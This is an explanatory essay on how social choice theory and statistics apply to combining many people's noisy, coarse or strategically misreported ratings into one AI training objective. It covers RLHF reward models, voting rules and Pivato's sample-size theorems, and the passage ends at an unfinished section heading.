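# Aggregating noisy and strategically misreported stakeholder values into AI objectives

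## What is being aggregated, and what would count as getting it right?

Aggregating preferences means combining the judgements of many people into one collective choice, as elections do with ballots. The formal study of this, social choice theory, goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the 1950s. Developers of AI systems now face a version of the same problem, because they usually train a chatbot towards a single objective although its users want different things. Their only evidence of what would be best for those users is a set of ratings and comparisons, some of them careless and some possibly dishonest.

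### From many judgements to one objective

The best-known way of turning human judgements into an objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already write fluently. The developer has the model write two responses to the same prompt and asks a human annotator which is better. Some developers instead ask for a ranking of several responses and split the ranking into pairs.

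From a large set of such choices the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives any response a number. The usual fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response z is

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The developer fits the reward function r by adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When that penalty is weak, a small gap in reward can shift much of the model's output from one response to another, so a small mistake in combining people's judgements can cause a large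 change in behaviour.

The formula uses one r for everybody and doesn't record who made which choice. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators firmly prefer y and 40 per cent firmly prefer z. The fitted gap between y and z is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The gap would be the same if everyone mildly preferred y and picked z by mistake 40 per cent of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach assumes annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting answers are noisy readings of one shared truth. Where people really do disagree, the fit acts as a voting rule (under idealised conditions the Borda rule, defined below), often without anyone having chosen that rule on its merits.

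In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should make this choice openly and draw on social choice theory. One of their proposals is to have a panel of people rank the same responses, then combine the rankings by an explicit rule before training the reward model. Replacing comparisons with a written list of principles, as in constitutional AI, doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide whose principles go on the list.

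### Utility and total welfare

Judging whether a rule gets the right answer requires a standard, and a common one is total welfare. A person's utility for an option is a number for how good that option is for her, and differences between these numbers measure how strongly she prefers one option to another. An option's total welfare, also called utilitarian welfare, is the sum of everyone's utilities for it. Average welfare ranks the options in the same order as long as the population stays fixed.

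The addition makes sense only if everyone's numbers use the same unit, and they may not. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, deals with this by giving each person i a constant cᵢ that converts her own scale into a common one. With n people, the welfare of option a is then

W(a) = (1/n) × [c₁u₁(a) + c₂u₂(a) + … + cₙuₙ(a)]

Pivato calls these numbers calibration constants, though "scale factors" is plainer. He considers them real but unobserved. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) argues against summing utilities on the grounds that people's behavior does not reveal these numbers either. If one person's utilities all doubled, she would still make the same choices for herself, but the option with the highest sum could change.

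The best-known argument for adding utilities is John Harsanyi's, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible utilities, and that the moral ranking of gambles works the same way. He also assumed that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and better if it is better for someone. It follows that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows why utilities add. Suppose one coin toss gives two people either a treat each or nothing, and another decides which one of them gets a treat. Each person has an even chance of a treat either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the moral ranking must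 be too. The moral value gained by treating both must therefore equal the gain from treating only one plus the gain from treating only the other.

The theorem does not fix the weights, which leaves it open to the standard objection that one person's utility cannot meaningfully be compared with another's. Lionel Robbins, in 1932, was an influential opponent of such comparisons. Arrow wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* links to the neoclassical economics of his day. If he was right, there is no fact about what the scale factors are, and the phrase "the option with the greatest total welfare" refers to nothing. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that people make these comparisons constantly, for instance when they wonder which friend would most enjoy a spare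 concert ticket. They often get them wrong, especially across cultural distance, but the possibility of error does not make a judgement meaningless. He did concede some hard cases, such as the delight that others claim to take in an esoteric art form that the observer does not enjoy. He also noted that summing requires only comparisons of gains and losses. Each person's zero point makes no difference, since moving it adds the same amount to every option.

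Amartya Sen raised a different worry, that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from attitudes to gambles and may not increase linearly with well-being. If utility grows with the square root of well-being, for example, adding utilities favours the badly off, so the theorem supports prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise numerical meaning independent of utility. The dispute about comparability matters more for aggregation, because a developer can work with unknown scale factors but has no correct aggregate to estimate if those factors do not exist.

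Maximising total welfare is one standard among several. The maximin rule ranks options by how the worst-off person fares, and leximin breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off. Prioritarians add up welfare but give more weight to gains for people who have little. Nash welfare multiplies utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The two options have the same sum, but the first has the higher product. Other standards give groups influence in proportion to their size. Under the proportional veto core, which Alamdari and colleagues adapt to AI policies, any group making up a given share of the population can block that same share of the options. Choosing among these standards is a moral decision that can't be settled by theorems about noisy reports. The narrower question here is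 whether a developer who has chosen to maximise total welfare can actually do so.

### Four obstacles

Pivato lists four difficulties for anyone who tries, and a small invented case illustrates them all. Ruth, Tom and Ines share an AI assistant, and its developer has to choose whether the assistant answers questions about medicines directly or refers the user to a doctor. Ruth lives hours from the nearest clinic and would benefit a lot from direct answers. Tom and Ines mildly prefer referral. In each cell, the first number is for answering and the second is for referring.

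| | True utility, common scale | Honest ratings, own scales | Comparison only | Ruth makes a mistake | Tom misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 / 2 | 4 / 1 | answer | 5 / 2 | 8 / 2 |
| Tom | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 | refer | 4 / 6 | 0 / 10 |
| Ines | 5 / 7 | 5 / 7 | refer | 5 / 7 | 5 / 7 |
| Total | 17 / 15 | 13 / 14 | 1 / 2 | 14 / 15 | 13 / 19 |
| Winner | answer | refer | refer | refer | refer |

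According to the true figures, the assistant should answer. Each of the other columns adds one obstacle, and in each of them referral wins instead.

The error in the second column of figures comes from unknown scale factors. Ruth gives low ratings, so an 8 on the common scale is a 4 on hers. Her scale factor is 2, while Tom's and Ines's are 1. A developer who adds the ratings without rescaling them gets 13 against 14, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake.

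Reports can also be coarse or incomplete. If the three are asked only which policy is better, one votes for answering and two vote for referring, and Ruth's gap of 6 points counts no more than Tom's gap of 2. Asking more people the same question does not by itself recover the lost information. Halpern and colleagues observe that a population split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences produces the same fifty-fifty result as one in which everyone is indifferent. In RLHF, the reports are also sparse because annotators compare only a few of the responses a model could give.

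Reports can also contain honest error, or noise. Ruth has never used an assistant that answers such questions, and she underrates it by 3 points. Pivato cites psychological research in which people predict their own future satisfaction badly, even in apparently simple decisions. Tiredness is another source of error. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, warns that the quality of annotators' labels may fall over a long session.

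Tom misreports deliberately. He expects answering to win narrowly and knows that the developer will add up the ratings, so he reports his 4 and 6 as 0 and 10. Tom gains 2 points of utility from the switch and Ruth loses 6. Ruth's mistake could as easily have gone the other way, and in a larger group someone else's mistake might have offset it. Tom, however, chooses the direction of his error, and everyone who shares his preference has a reason to misreport in the same direction.

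### The rules, and some terms for judging them

A handful of rules recur in the research on this problem.

- Averaging scores: each person rates every option, and the highest average wins.
- Plurality: each person names one favourite, and the option with the most mentions wins.
- Approval: each person marks every option she finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins.
- Borda: each person ranks the m options, giving m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second and so on down to 0 for the last. The highest total wins. Borda and plurality are both scoring rules, in which each ballot gives every option points and the points are summed.
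- Condorcet rules: an option that beats every other in a majority vote between the two is a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet rule is any rule that elects such an option whenever there is one.
- Median: each option's collective rating is the middle one of the ratings it receives, and the highest median wins.
- Random dictatorship: a lottery picks one person, and her favourite wins.

The choice of voting rule can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Under Borda, C wins. Under instant runoff, which strikes out the option with the fewest first places and recounts, A wins. Under ranked pairs, a Condorcet rule, B wins. These ballots have no Condorcet winner because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

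A person is pivotal if her report alone changes the outcome, as Tom's did. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because the person drawn does best by naming her true favourite, and nobody else's report has any effect. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that most familiar rules are not strategyproof once there are three or more options.

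The median is a partial exception. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 while two others give it a 6. If she reports 0, she lowers the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. If she only wants the collective rating to be close to her own, she cannot gain by lying when the median is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this protection can fail once the ratings are used to pick a winner. Honest reports can also lead to a bad outcome. When Ruth, Tom and Ines report truthfully, the median is 5 for answering and 6 for referring, so the worse policy wins.

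Distortion measures how bad such a miss can be. Choosing referral yields 15 points of welfare where 17 were available, a ratio of about 1.13. A rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all the utilities that fit the reports, so a rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option. The comparisons alone, one for answering and two for referring, also fit a case in which Ruth's utilities are 10 for answering and 0 for referring, while Tom and Ines put answering at 5 and referring slightly higher. Majority rule then yields about 10 points where 20 were available, a ratio of about 2. The ratio can't get worse than that if each person's two utilities must add up to 10. Without some such limit it has no ceiling, because Tom's and Ines's utilities could all be close to zero.

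## Why does averaging cancel noise, and how many people does it take?

Honest mistakes like Ruth's go in different directions, so most of the error disappears when a developer averages many ratings.

Statisticians usually measure the size of an error by its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or by its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. When errors are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. So the sum of n errors, each with a standard deviation of 3, has a standard deviation of 3√n. Dividing by n to get the average reduces this to 3/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many people. The standard deviation of the average is 0.3 for 100 people and 0.03 for 10,000.

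Pivato also treats the unknown scale factors as random errors to average away. He traces this idea to the economist Abba Lerner, who argued in 1944 that if nobody knows who benefits most from extra money, and everyone benefits less from each further unit, dividing money equally gives the highest expected total welfare.

### Pivato's theorem

Let vᵢ(a) be the rating that person i reports for option a. It is her utility on her own scale plus an error, so vᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) + εᵢ(a). The developer averages the n reports for each option to get V(a) and picks the option with the highest V. What the developer wants to maximise is the true average welfare W(a), which is the average of cᵢuᵢ(a). Theorem 1 of the 2013 working paper assumes that:

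- the scale factors cᵢ are independent of one another and of the errors, and each has mean 1 and variance at most σc²;
- for any given option, different people's errors are independent, with mean 0 and variance at most σε²;
- for any given option, the average of uᵢ(a)² over the n people is below M².

The developer also chooses a tolerated shortfall δ and a tolerated probability p of exceeding it. According to the theorem, if

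n ≥ 8(M²σc² + σε²) / (pδ²)

then the option with the highest average rating has welfare within δ of the best available, with probability at least 1 − p.

The theorem assumes nothing about how preferences are distributed, beyond the limit on their size. It still holds if some people are more error-prone than others, or if one person's errors on different options are related, as when a rater marks everything down on a bad day.

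The limit M depends on where each person's zero is. Adding 100 to everyone's utility for every option leaves the ranking by W unchanged, but it raises M² to around 10,000 and makes the bound useless. A useful bound requires putting the zero near the middle of each person's range.

The shortfall δ is per person, so with 600,000 people a shortfall of 0.2 totals 120,000 points. Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, defends measuring it per person by comparing traffic laws. If one law leads to 100 deaths a year and another leads to 300 in an otherwise similar country with ten times the population, the second law is safer. Similarly, judging voting rules by total shortfall would make them look worse in larger societies just because there are more people to count.

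### From variance to a number of people

The proof begins with the gap between the truth and the average report for one option:

W(a) − V(a) = (1/n) × the sum over all i of [(cᵢ − 1)uᵢ(a) − εᵢ(a)]

Every bracket has mean 0, because cᵢ has mean 1 and the error has mean 0. Its variance is at most uᵢ(a)²σc² + σε². Adding these up, dividing by n² and using the limit on the average of uᵢ(a)² gives

variance of W(a) − V(a) ≤ (M²σc² + σε²) / n

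Chebyshev's inequality turns a variance into a probability. For any random quantity, the chance of landing more than a distance s from the mean is at most the variance divided by s². With s = δ/2,

P(|W(a) − V(a)| > δ/2) ≤ 4(M²σc² + σε²) / (nδ²)

When n satisfies the theorem's condition, the right-hand side is at most p/2.

The last step compares the option with the highest true welfare to the winner, which has the highest average report. If the winner's true welfare is more than δ lower, then the average reports either understate the best option's welfare by more than δ/2 or overstate the winner's by more than δ/2. Pivato bounds the probability of each error by p/2, so the probability that the winner falls short by more than δ is at most p.

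In his example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, and people's utilities for any one option are spread evenly over an interval no longer than 10. M = 5 is then large enough. He sets σc² = 1 and σε² = 5, so M²σc² + σε² is 25 + 5 = 30. With δ = 0.2, about 1.1 per cent of the full range, and p = 0.01, the condition is

n ≥ 8 × 30 / (0.01 × 0.04) = 600,000

Most of the 30 comes from the unknown scale factors. If everyone reported her own utilities perfectly, the requirement would only fall to 500,000.

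### The winner is not a fixed option

The last step is mistaken because the Chebyshev bound holds for an option named in advance, whereas the winner is picked using the reports themselves. An option is more likely to win if the errors happened to raise its average. Suppose that 1,000 options are equally good and each average report has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top option will typically be overrated by about 0.32. The truly best option isn't fixed in advance either, because which option is best depends on the random scale factors.

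The repair is to require that all m averages be accurate at once. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than δ/2 is at most m times the chance for a single option, which gives

n ≥ 4m(M²σc² + σε²) / (pδ²)

With two options this is the original formula. With seven, the example needs 2.1 million people instead of 600,000.

The extra factor is needed because the original formula can fail. Suppose that all scale factors are 1, and that each person's error on each option is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently across options. One option is worth 0.5 to everybody, and many others are worth 0. With enough of these worthless options, some will get an error of +1 from every person, and so an average report of 1. The good option loses because its average report is only about 0.5. This can happen with any number of people if the list of options is long enough, and the working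 paper allows an infinite list.

The later versions correct this. Pivato published *Statistical utilitarianism* as a book chapter in 2016. His article on scoring rules from the same year assumes a finite set of options and quotes the theorem from the 2016 version with the factor 4m. The working paper's figure of 600,000 is therefore the answer for two options.

### What the shape of the errors changes

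If errors are ordinary, even 600,000 people is far more than necessary. With that many, the gap between W and V has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so the allowance of 0.1 for each option is about 14 standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality requires so many people because it uses only the variance, so it must also hold when almost all errors are tiny and a very few are enormous.

A stronger assumption gives a much smaller number. An error X with mean 0 is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy K if the mean of e^(λX) is at most e^(Kλ²/2) for every number λ. In practice this means that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with variance K. Normal errors satisfy the condition with K equal to their variance, and bounded errors always satisfy it for some K. The proxy is never smaller than the variance. Averaging n independent errors divides the proxy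 by n, and the chance of a large miss then falls exponentially:

P(|W(a) − V(a)| > δ/2) ≤ 2e^(−nδ²/(8K))

Requiring this for all m options at once gives

n ≥ (8K/δ²) × ln(2m/p)

If the combined error from scale factors and reports has a variance proxy of 30, Pivato's example with seven options needs about 43,000 people. The number of options and the tolerated probability now appear only inside a logarithm, as the following figures for δ = 0.2 and p = 0.01 show.

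| Options | People needed, knowing only that the variance is 30 | People needed, sub-Gaussian with proxy 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600,000 | 36,000 |
| 7 | 2.1 million | 43,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 million | 73,000 |
| 1 million | 300 billion | 115,000 |

In general, no proof can get the smaller numbers for a plain average without the extra assumption. Olivier Catoni proved in 2012 that for any variance and any small p, there is a distribution for which the average misses by an amount proportional to 1/√p, as *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (2013) explains. Such distributions have heavy tails, which make points extremely far from the mean much more probable, according to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024).

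Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the type of error. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 can't be wrong by more than 10 points, so reporting errors are automatically sub-Gaussian. Scale factors have no such limit. A decision about medical answers might matter a thousand times more to someone with a rare disease than to a typical user. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a scale factor of 1,000 and everyone else has one of about 0.9. The mean is still 1, but the variance is about 100, and the formula for seven options then gives about 175 million people. Chebyshev-type bounds are loose, so I would not treat that as an exact requirement, but the variation caused by a few people with very high stakes is clearly harder to average out than the errors of many careless raters.

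### When the options are everything a model might do

A list of seven options suits a developer who is choosing among a few written policies, but training a chatbot means choosing among all the replies it could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens. The Chebyshev bound is useless at this scale, since it already requires 9 billion people for 30,000 options. The exponential bound requires about 6.5 million people, a large but conceivable number.

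A model also answers many different prompts. If welfare is an average over prompts, the developer can pick the best reply to each prompt separately, and a million prompts add only about 83,000 people to the number needed.

These figures assume that every person rates every option, which is impossible with 10^470 replies. Developers instead collect ratings of a few replies and fit a reward model that predicts the rest. The number of people needed then depends on how flexible the reward model is. The usual method is to replace a very large class of functions with a finite set of stand-ins, chosen so that every function in the class is close to one of them, and to apply the bound to the stand-ins. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (2025) uses this method to estimate a large class of means at once under heavy tails. If utility is a weighted sum of d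 features of a reply, the logarithm of the number of stand-ins grows roughly in proportion to d, and so does the number of people needed.

The selection problem also gets worse with more options. Training searches for replies with high predicted ratings, and some of those predictions are high only because of errors. The penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps because it effectively shortens the list of replies that training can select.

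### Asking everyone, or asking a sample

In Pivato's theorem, the n people who report are the same n people whose welfare counts. His example is a polity of 600,000 people who all vote. An AI developer with a hundred million users will ask only some of them, which changes the calculation in two ways.

A random sample adds a new error, because the people in it may have different utilities from everyone else. But it makes the scale factors less of a problem. Their effect depends on how far the average of cᵢuᵢ(a) over the whole affected population strays from the average of uᵢ(a), so it shrinks with the size N of the population, whatever the size of the sample. If σu² is the variance of utilities across people, the variance of the total error is roughly

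(σu² + σε²)/n + M²σc²/N

In Pivato's example, σu² is at most 8.33, so the first term is 13.33/n instead of the theorem's 30/n. The second term is negligible with a hundred million users, but in a town of 10,000 people it leaves a standard deviation of 0.05, even if everyone answers without error.

If the population is large and ratings run from 0 to 10, the developer doesn't need to assume anything about tails. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard exponential bound for bounded quantities, shows that a sample of about 36,000 people is enough for seven options with δ = 0.2 and p = 0.01. This holds only if the sample is random and the reports are unbiased. If the people who answer differ systematically from those who don't, a larger sample collected the same way won't correct the bias.

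Some reports have no upper limit, such as the amount of money a person would pay for a feature. These reports are prone to heavy tails, and the median of means then does better than the plain average. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) describes this estimator, which splits the reports into k groups of equal size, averages each group, and takes the median of the k averages. A few extreme reports can distort their groups' averages, but they can't move the median far unless they distort about half of the groups.

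In Pivato's example, 240,000 people are enough if they are split randomly into 30 groups of 8,000 and each option's value is estimated by the median of the group averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group's average is within 0.1 of the truth with probability at least 5/6. The median can be off by more than 0.1 only if at least 15 of the 30 averages are, which has a probability of at most about 0.0013. The probability that this happens for any of the seven options is therefore below 0.01. The plain average needs about 930,000 people for the same guarantee.

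Taking the median of group averages differs from taking the median of individual ratings, which chose the worse policy for Ruth, Tom and Ines. Averaging within large groups first preserves the information about how strongly people feel. *Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023) reviews newer estimators that are nearly as accurate as a plain average would be with normal errors, some of which assume only a finite variance. Accuracy close to that would take about 19,000 people in this example. None of these methods helps with heavy-tailed scale factors, because the reports contain no information about them.

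### The best option, or one nearly as good

Finding the best option itself can take many more people than finding one within δ of it. Pivato derives a corollary showing that if the best option beats the runner-up by more than δ, then an option within δ of the best must be the best. The developer therefore has to set δ below this gap, and the number of people required grows with the inverse square of the gap. In the seven-option example, reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the number from 43,000 to 4.3 million. The developer usually doesn't know the gap beforehand, and it is likely to be small when there are many options.

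Adding more people may not make it easier to identify the best option. Suppose that everyone's utility for every option is an independent draw from the same distribution, an assumption voting theorists call impartial culture. In a large population, all the options then have nearly the same average utility. The gap between the best and the next best shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as fast as the noise does, so the chance of picking the best option never approaches 1, although the welfare lost by picking another one does approach zero. Pivato's 2016 article avoids this problem by assuming a minimum gap that doesn't depend on n, and drops that assumption when the goal is only to come within δ. Coming within δ is the sensible goal for most purposes, since a developer who can't tell two options apart with 100,000 ratings loses little by choosing the wrong one.

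### What more people cannot fix

The theorem requires errors with mean 0. Suppose referring users to a doctor is better than answering directly by 0.5 points per person, but people overrate direct answers by 1 point on average because they think the assistant is more reliable than it is. The average report then favours direct answers by 0.5 points. A small group may still choose the right policy by luck, but a large group will choose the wrong one almost every time, so adding people makes the outcome worse.

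Bias affects the ranking only if it differs between options. If people overrate everything by 1 point, the ranking doesn't change. In a very large population, the loss from bias is at most the difference between the most overrated option's bias and the most underrated option's. A bounded rating scale also creates bias, because someone whose true rating is 10 out of 10 can only err downwards. Options that many people love will therefore look slightly worse than they are.

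Averaging also fails to cancel errors that people share, even when those errors have a mean of 0. Suppose each person's error has a variance of 30, of which 0.3 comes from something that affects everybody in the same way, such as a misleading news story. The variance of the average error then stays above 0.3, however many people are included. This shared error would be hard to notice in a small study, because the correlation between any two people's errors is only 0.3/30, or 0.01.

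| People | Standard deviation of the average error, independent errors | Standard deviation, pairwise correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| 1 million | 0.0055 | 0.55 |

However many people take part, the result is never more accurate than an average of 100 independent reports. If each option has its own normally distributed shared error of this size, and two options differ by δ = 0.2, the worse one wins about 40 per cent of the time.

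Averaging can still work when people's errors are correlated. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a broad class of rules based on averaging still finds the correct answer in the limit if the average covariance between people (their correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations) shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This condition can hold when people influence one another through a social network, as long as the network is not too densely connected. It can also hold after people have discussed the question, provided that no individual has too much influence. It fails when everyone relies on the same few sources. Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2004 that even a huge group of voters is then no more reliable than those sources. Annotators who work from one set of instructions could be in that position, but this would need to be tested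 empirically.

Similarly, the scale factors must have the same mean for everyone, whatever their preferences. Take a city of 600,000 people in which a third are like Ruth, a third like Tom and a third like Ines. Everyone reports honestly and without error. Direct answers get an average rating of 4.33 and referral gets 4.67, although the true averages are 5.67 and 5. A larger city would not fix this, because the people with the larger scale factor are the ones who want direct answers. If instead a third of each type had a scale factor of 2 and the rest had 1, referral would be the better policy and the ratings would rank the two policies correctly.

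In his working paper, Pivato calls the assumption of mean 1 harmless because if a person's scale factor has some other mean, that mean can be absorbed into her utility function. This is correct for W, but it doesn't help the developer, who sees ratings on each person's own scale and would need to know the mean to adjust them. The version of the theorem quoted in the 2016 article requires everyone's scale factor to have the same mean.

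This seems to be the most doubtful assumption for AI systems that serve very different people. People who depend on a feature, like Ruth, are often a minority with distinctive preferences, and if they also use the rating scale cautiously, the average undercounts them at any sample size. Correcting the error requires evidence about how much each group has at stake, such as how far its members live from a clinic, rather than more ratings of the same kind.

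## Can rankings and approvals stand in for utilities?

Averaging requires numbers, but developers often collect something simpler, such as a ranking of several responses, a choice between two, or a thumbs-up click. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) notes that most people can rank options much more easily than they can assign each a utility. A ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone feels, but if the missing information behaves like random error, its effect will average out across a large group.

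### A ranking as a noisy rating

Suppose a person ranks three options by their utility to her, and those utilities are random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. On average, the largest of three such numbers is 7.5, the middle one is 5 and the smallest is 2.5. A developer who sees only her ranking can therefore enter 7.5, 5 and 2.5 as if they were her ratings. Each entry will probably be wrong for her, but the errors average 0.

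Statisticians call sorted random draws order statistics, and Pivato uses them to extend his theorem from ratings to rankings. In his model, each person's m utilities are independent draws from a single distribution, sorted into her order of preference. An option earns sₖ points from everyone who ranks it kth, where sₖ is the expected value of the kth largest of m draws. The difference between a person's real utility and sₖ takes the place of the reporting error in the theorem about ratings, and the rest of the proof carries over. The option with the most points has welfare within δ of the best available, with probability at least 1 − p, if

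n ≥ C₁/p and n ≥ C₂/(pδ²)

When δ is small, the second condition is stricter, and it has the same 1/(pδ²) rate as the ratings theorem. The constants depend on the distribution and on the variance of the scale factors. The distribution must have a finite fourth moment (the average of the fourth power of a draw), which excludes very heavy tails. The working paper sets C₂ at 16(M²σc² + σε²), where σε² is now the largest variance among the order statistics. This value is wrong because of the same mistake as in the last step of the ratings theorem. The multiplier should be 8m instead of 16, and the two agree only when there are two options.

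Using a ranking adds moderate noise. With three options and utilities between 0 and 10, replacing exact utilities with points adds an error with a variance of at most 5, which is the variance Pivato assumed for reporting error in his example with 600,000 people. The maximum falls to 2.8 with seven options and 1.1 with twenty, because each utility has less room to vary between those of the options ranked above and below it. If the model is right, a long ranking is about as useful as a fairly careful set of ratings.

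The model allows any mixture of rankings in the population. Its restrictive assumption is that the strength of people's preferences is independent of their ranking, so people who rank direct medical answers first can't, on average, care more about the choice than people who rank referral first.

### How many points each rank should earn

With three options and a symmetric distribution, the right points are Borda's. If the distribution is symmetric about a value c, reflecting every draw to the other side of c leaves the distribution unchanged. The reflection swaps the largest and smallest draws and keeps the middle one in the middle. The expected largest draw is therefore as far above c as the expected smallest is below it, and the expected middle draw is c. The points are then c + a, c and c − a, for some positive a. Subtracting c − a from each and dividing by a gives Borda's 2, 1 and 0,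 and neither step changes the winner. Jose Apesteguia and colleagues had conjectured in 2011, from simulations, that Borda was the best scoring rule for three options in large populations, and Pivato confirmed it for symmetric distributions.

The appropriate scores are different if utilities have a skewed distribution. Under an exponential distribution, where small values are common and large ones are rare, the middle option's score should be a third of the way from the bottom score to the top one, instead of halfway.

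With four or more options, Borda's points may be wrong even for a symmetric distribution. The table shows the right points for seven options under three distributions, rescaled so that first place earns 1 and last place earns −1. Pivato gives the figures for the normal distribution, and the exponential column comes from the same method.

| Rank | Uniform (Borda) | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
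| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 3rd | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.22 |
| 4th | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 5th | −0.33 | −0.26 | −0.70 |
| 6th | −0.67 | −0.56 | −0.86 |
| 7th | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When utilities are drawn from a normal distribution, most cluster around the mean, so a typical person has strong feelings about her best and worst options and is fairly indifferent among the rest. Exponential draws produce one clear favourite, so the points assigned to each rank move towards those of plurality, which counts only first choices.

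These differences can decide the result. Suppose half the population ranks A first and B second, and the other half ranks B third and A fourth. Under Borda, A and B tie with an average of 0.5. A leads 0.50 to 0.41 with the normal points and 0.25 to −0.02 with the exponential points. A developer therefore needs evidence about how utilities are distributed before choosing the points, and rankings alone don't provide it.

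### Approvals

On some questions, people regard every option as either acceptable or unacceptable. One person may accept 60 per cent of the options and another only 10 per cent. Sorted draws from one distribution can't describe both people, because the draws would give everyone roughly the same number of acceptable options.

Pivato handles this case with two distributions. Options that a person considers "good enough" have positive utilities drawn from one distribution, and options she considers "bad" have zero or negative utilities drawn from the other. She approves exactly the good ones. If the two distributions have means g and b, the developer can treat each approval as a rating of g and each missing approval as a rating of b. An option with 70 per cent approval then has an average rating of 0.7g + 0.3b. Since g is greater than b, the option with the most approvals also has the highest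 average rating, so the developer doesn't need to know g or b. The number of people required again grows in proportion to 1/(pδ²).

Approvals can stand in for utilities only if an approval means the same thing whoever gives it. Some users click thumbs-up for any usable answer, and others only for an outstanding one. Suppose 60 per cent of users are lenient, get 1 point of utility from answer A and approve it. The other 40 per cent get 5 points from answer B but approve only answers worth more than 6. If each group gets nothing from the other answer, A has 60 per cent approval and B has none, although B provides an average of 2 points per user and A only 0.6.

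### When the majority picks the better option

With only two options, A and B, every scoring rule amounts to a majority vote. Consider the difference between each person's utility for A and her utility for B. The mean of these differences is positive if A has more total welfare, and the median is positive if most people prefer A. The majority therefore picks the option with more total welfare exactly when the mean and the median have the same sign.

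Pivato (2014) builds on this observation in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*. If the mean and median differences have the same sign for every pair of options, majority preferences follow the order of total welfare, so they can't form a cycle. The option with the greatest welfare is then a Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet rule elects it. The signs must agree whenever the mean difference is larger than the standard deviation of the differences, because a median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. When the mean difference is smaller, whether the signs agree depends on the distribution.

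Pivato assumes that each person's set of utilities is an independent draw from one joint distribution, and that the mean and median difference have the same sign in that distribution for every pair. A multivariate normal distribution qualifies as long as no two options have the same mean. He then proves that the signs will very probably agree in the actual population too, if it is large. The chance that they disagree for at least one pair is less than

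(m²/2) × (2√n × qⁿ + C/n)

The part with q accounts for the risk that the population's majority differs from the underlying distribution's. If the most closely contested pair splits 60–40, q is 2√(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.98. The part with C accounts for the risk that the population's welfare ranking differs from the underlying distribution's. C is the variance of the utility difference divided by the square of its mean, for the pair where this ratio is largest.

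In Pivato's example, 10,000 people choose among seven options, with q = 0.98 and C = 10. The first part of the bound is negligible because 0.98 to the power of 10,000 is so small. The second is 24.5 × 0.001, or about 0.025, so the probability that there is a Condorcet winner and that it has the greatest welfare is at least 97.5 per cent. The bound is loose because its C/n term comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If the differences were normally distributed, a population of this size would almost always have a Condorcet winner with the greatest welfare.

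Pivato proves a similar result for spatial models, which political scientists use to represent policies and voters' ideal policies as points. If the ideal points follow a normal distribution, and each voter's utility falls with the square of a policy's distance from their ideal, the policy nearest the centre of the distribution will very probably be both the Condorcet winner and the best for total welfare.

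### When the minority cares more

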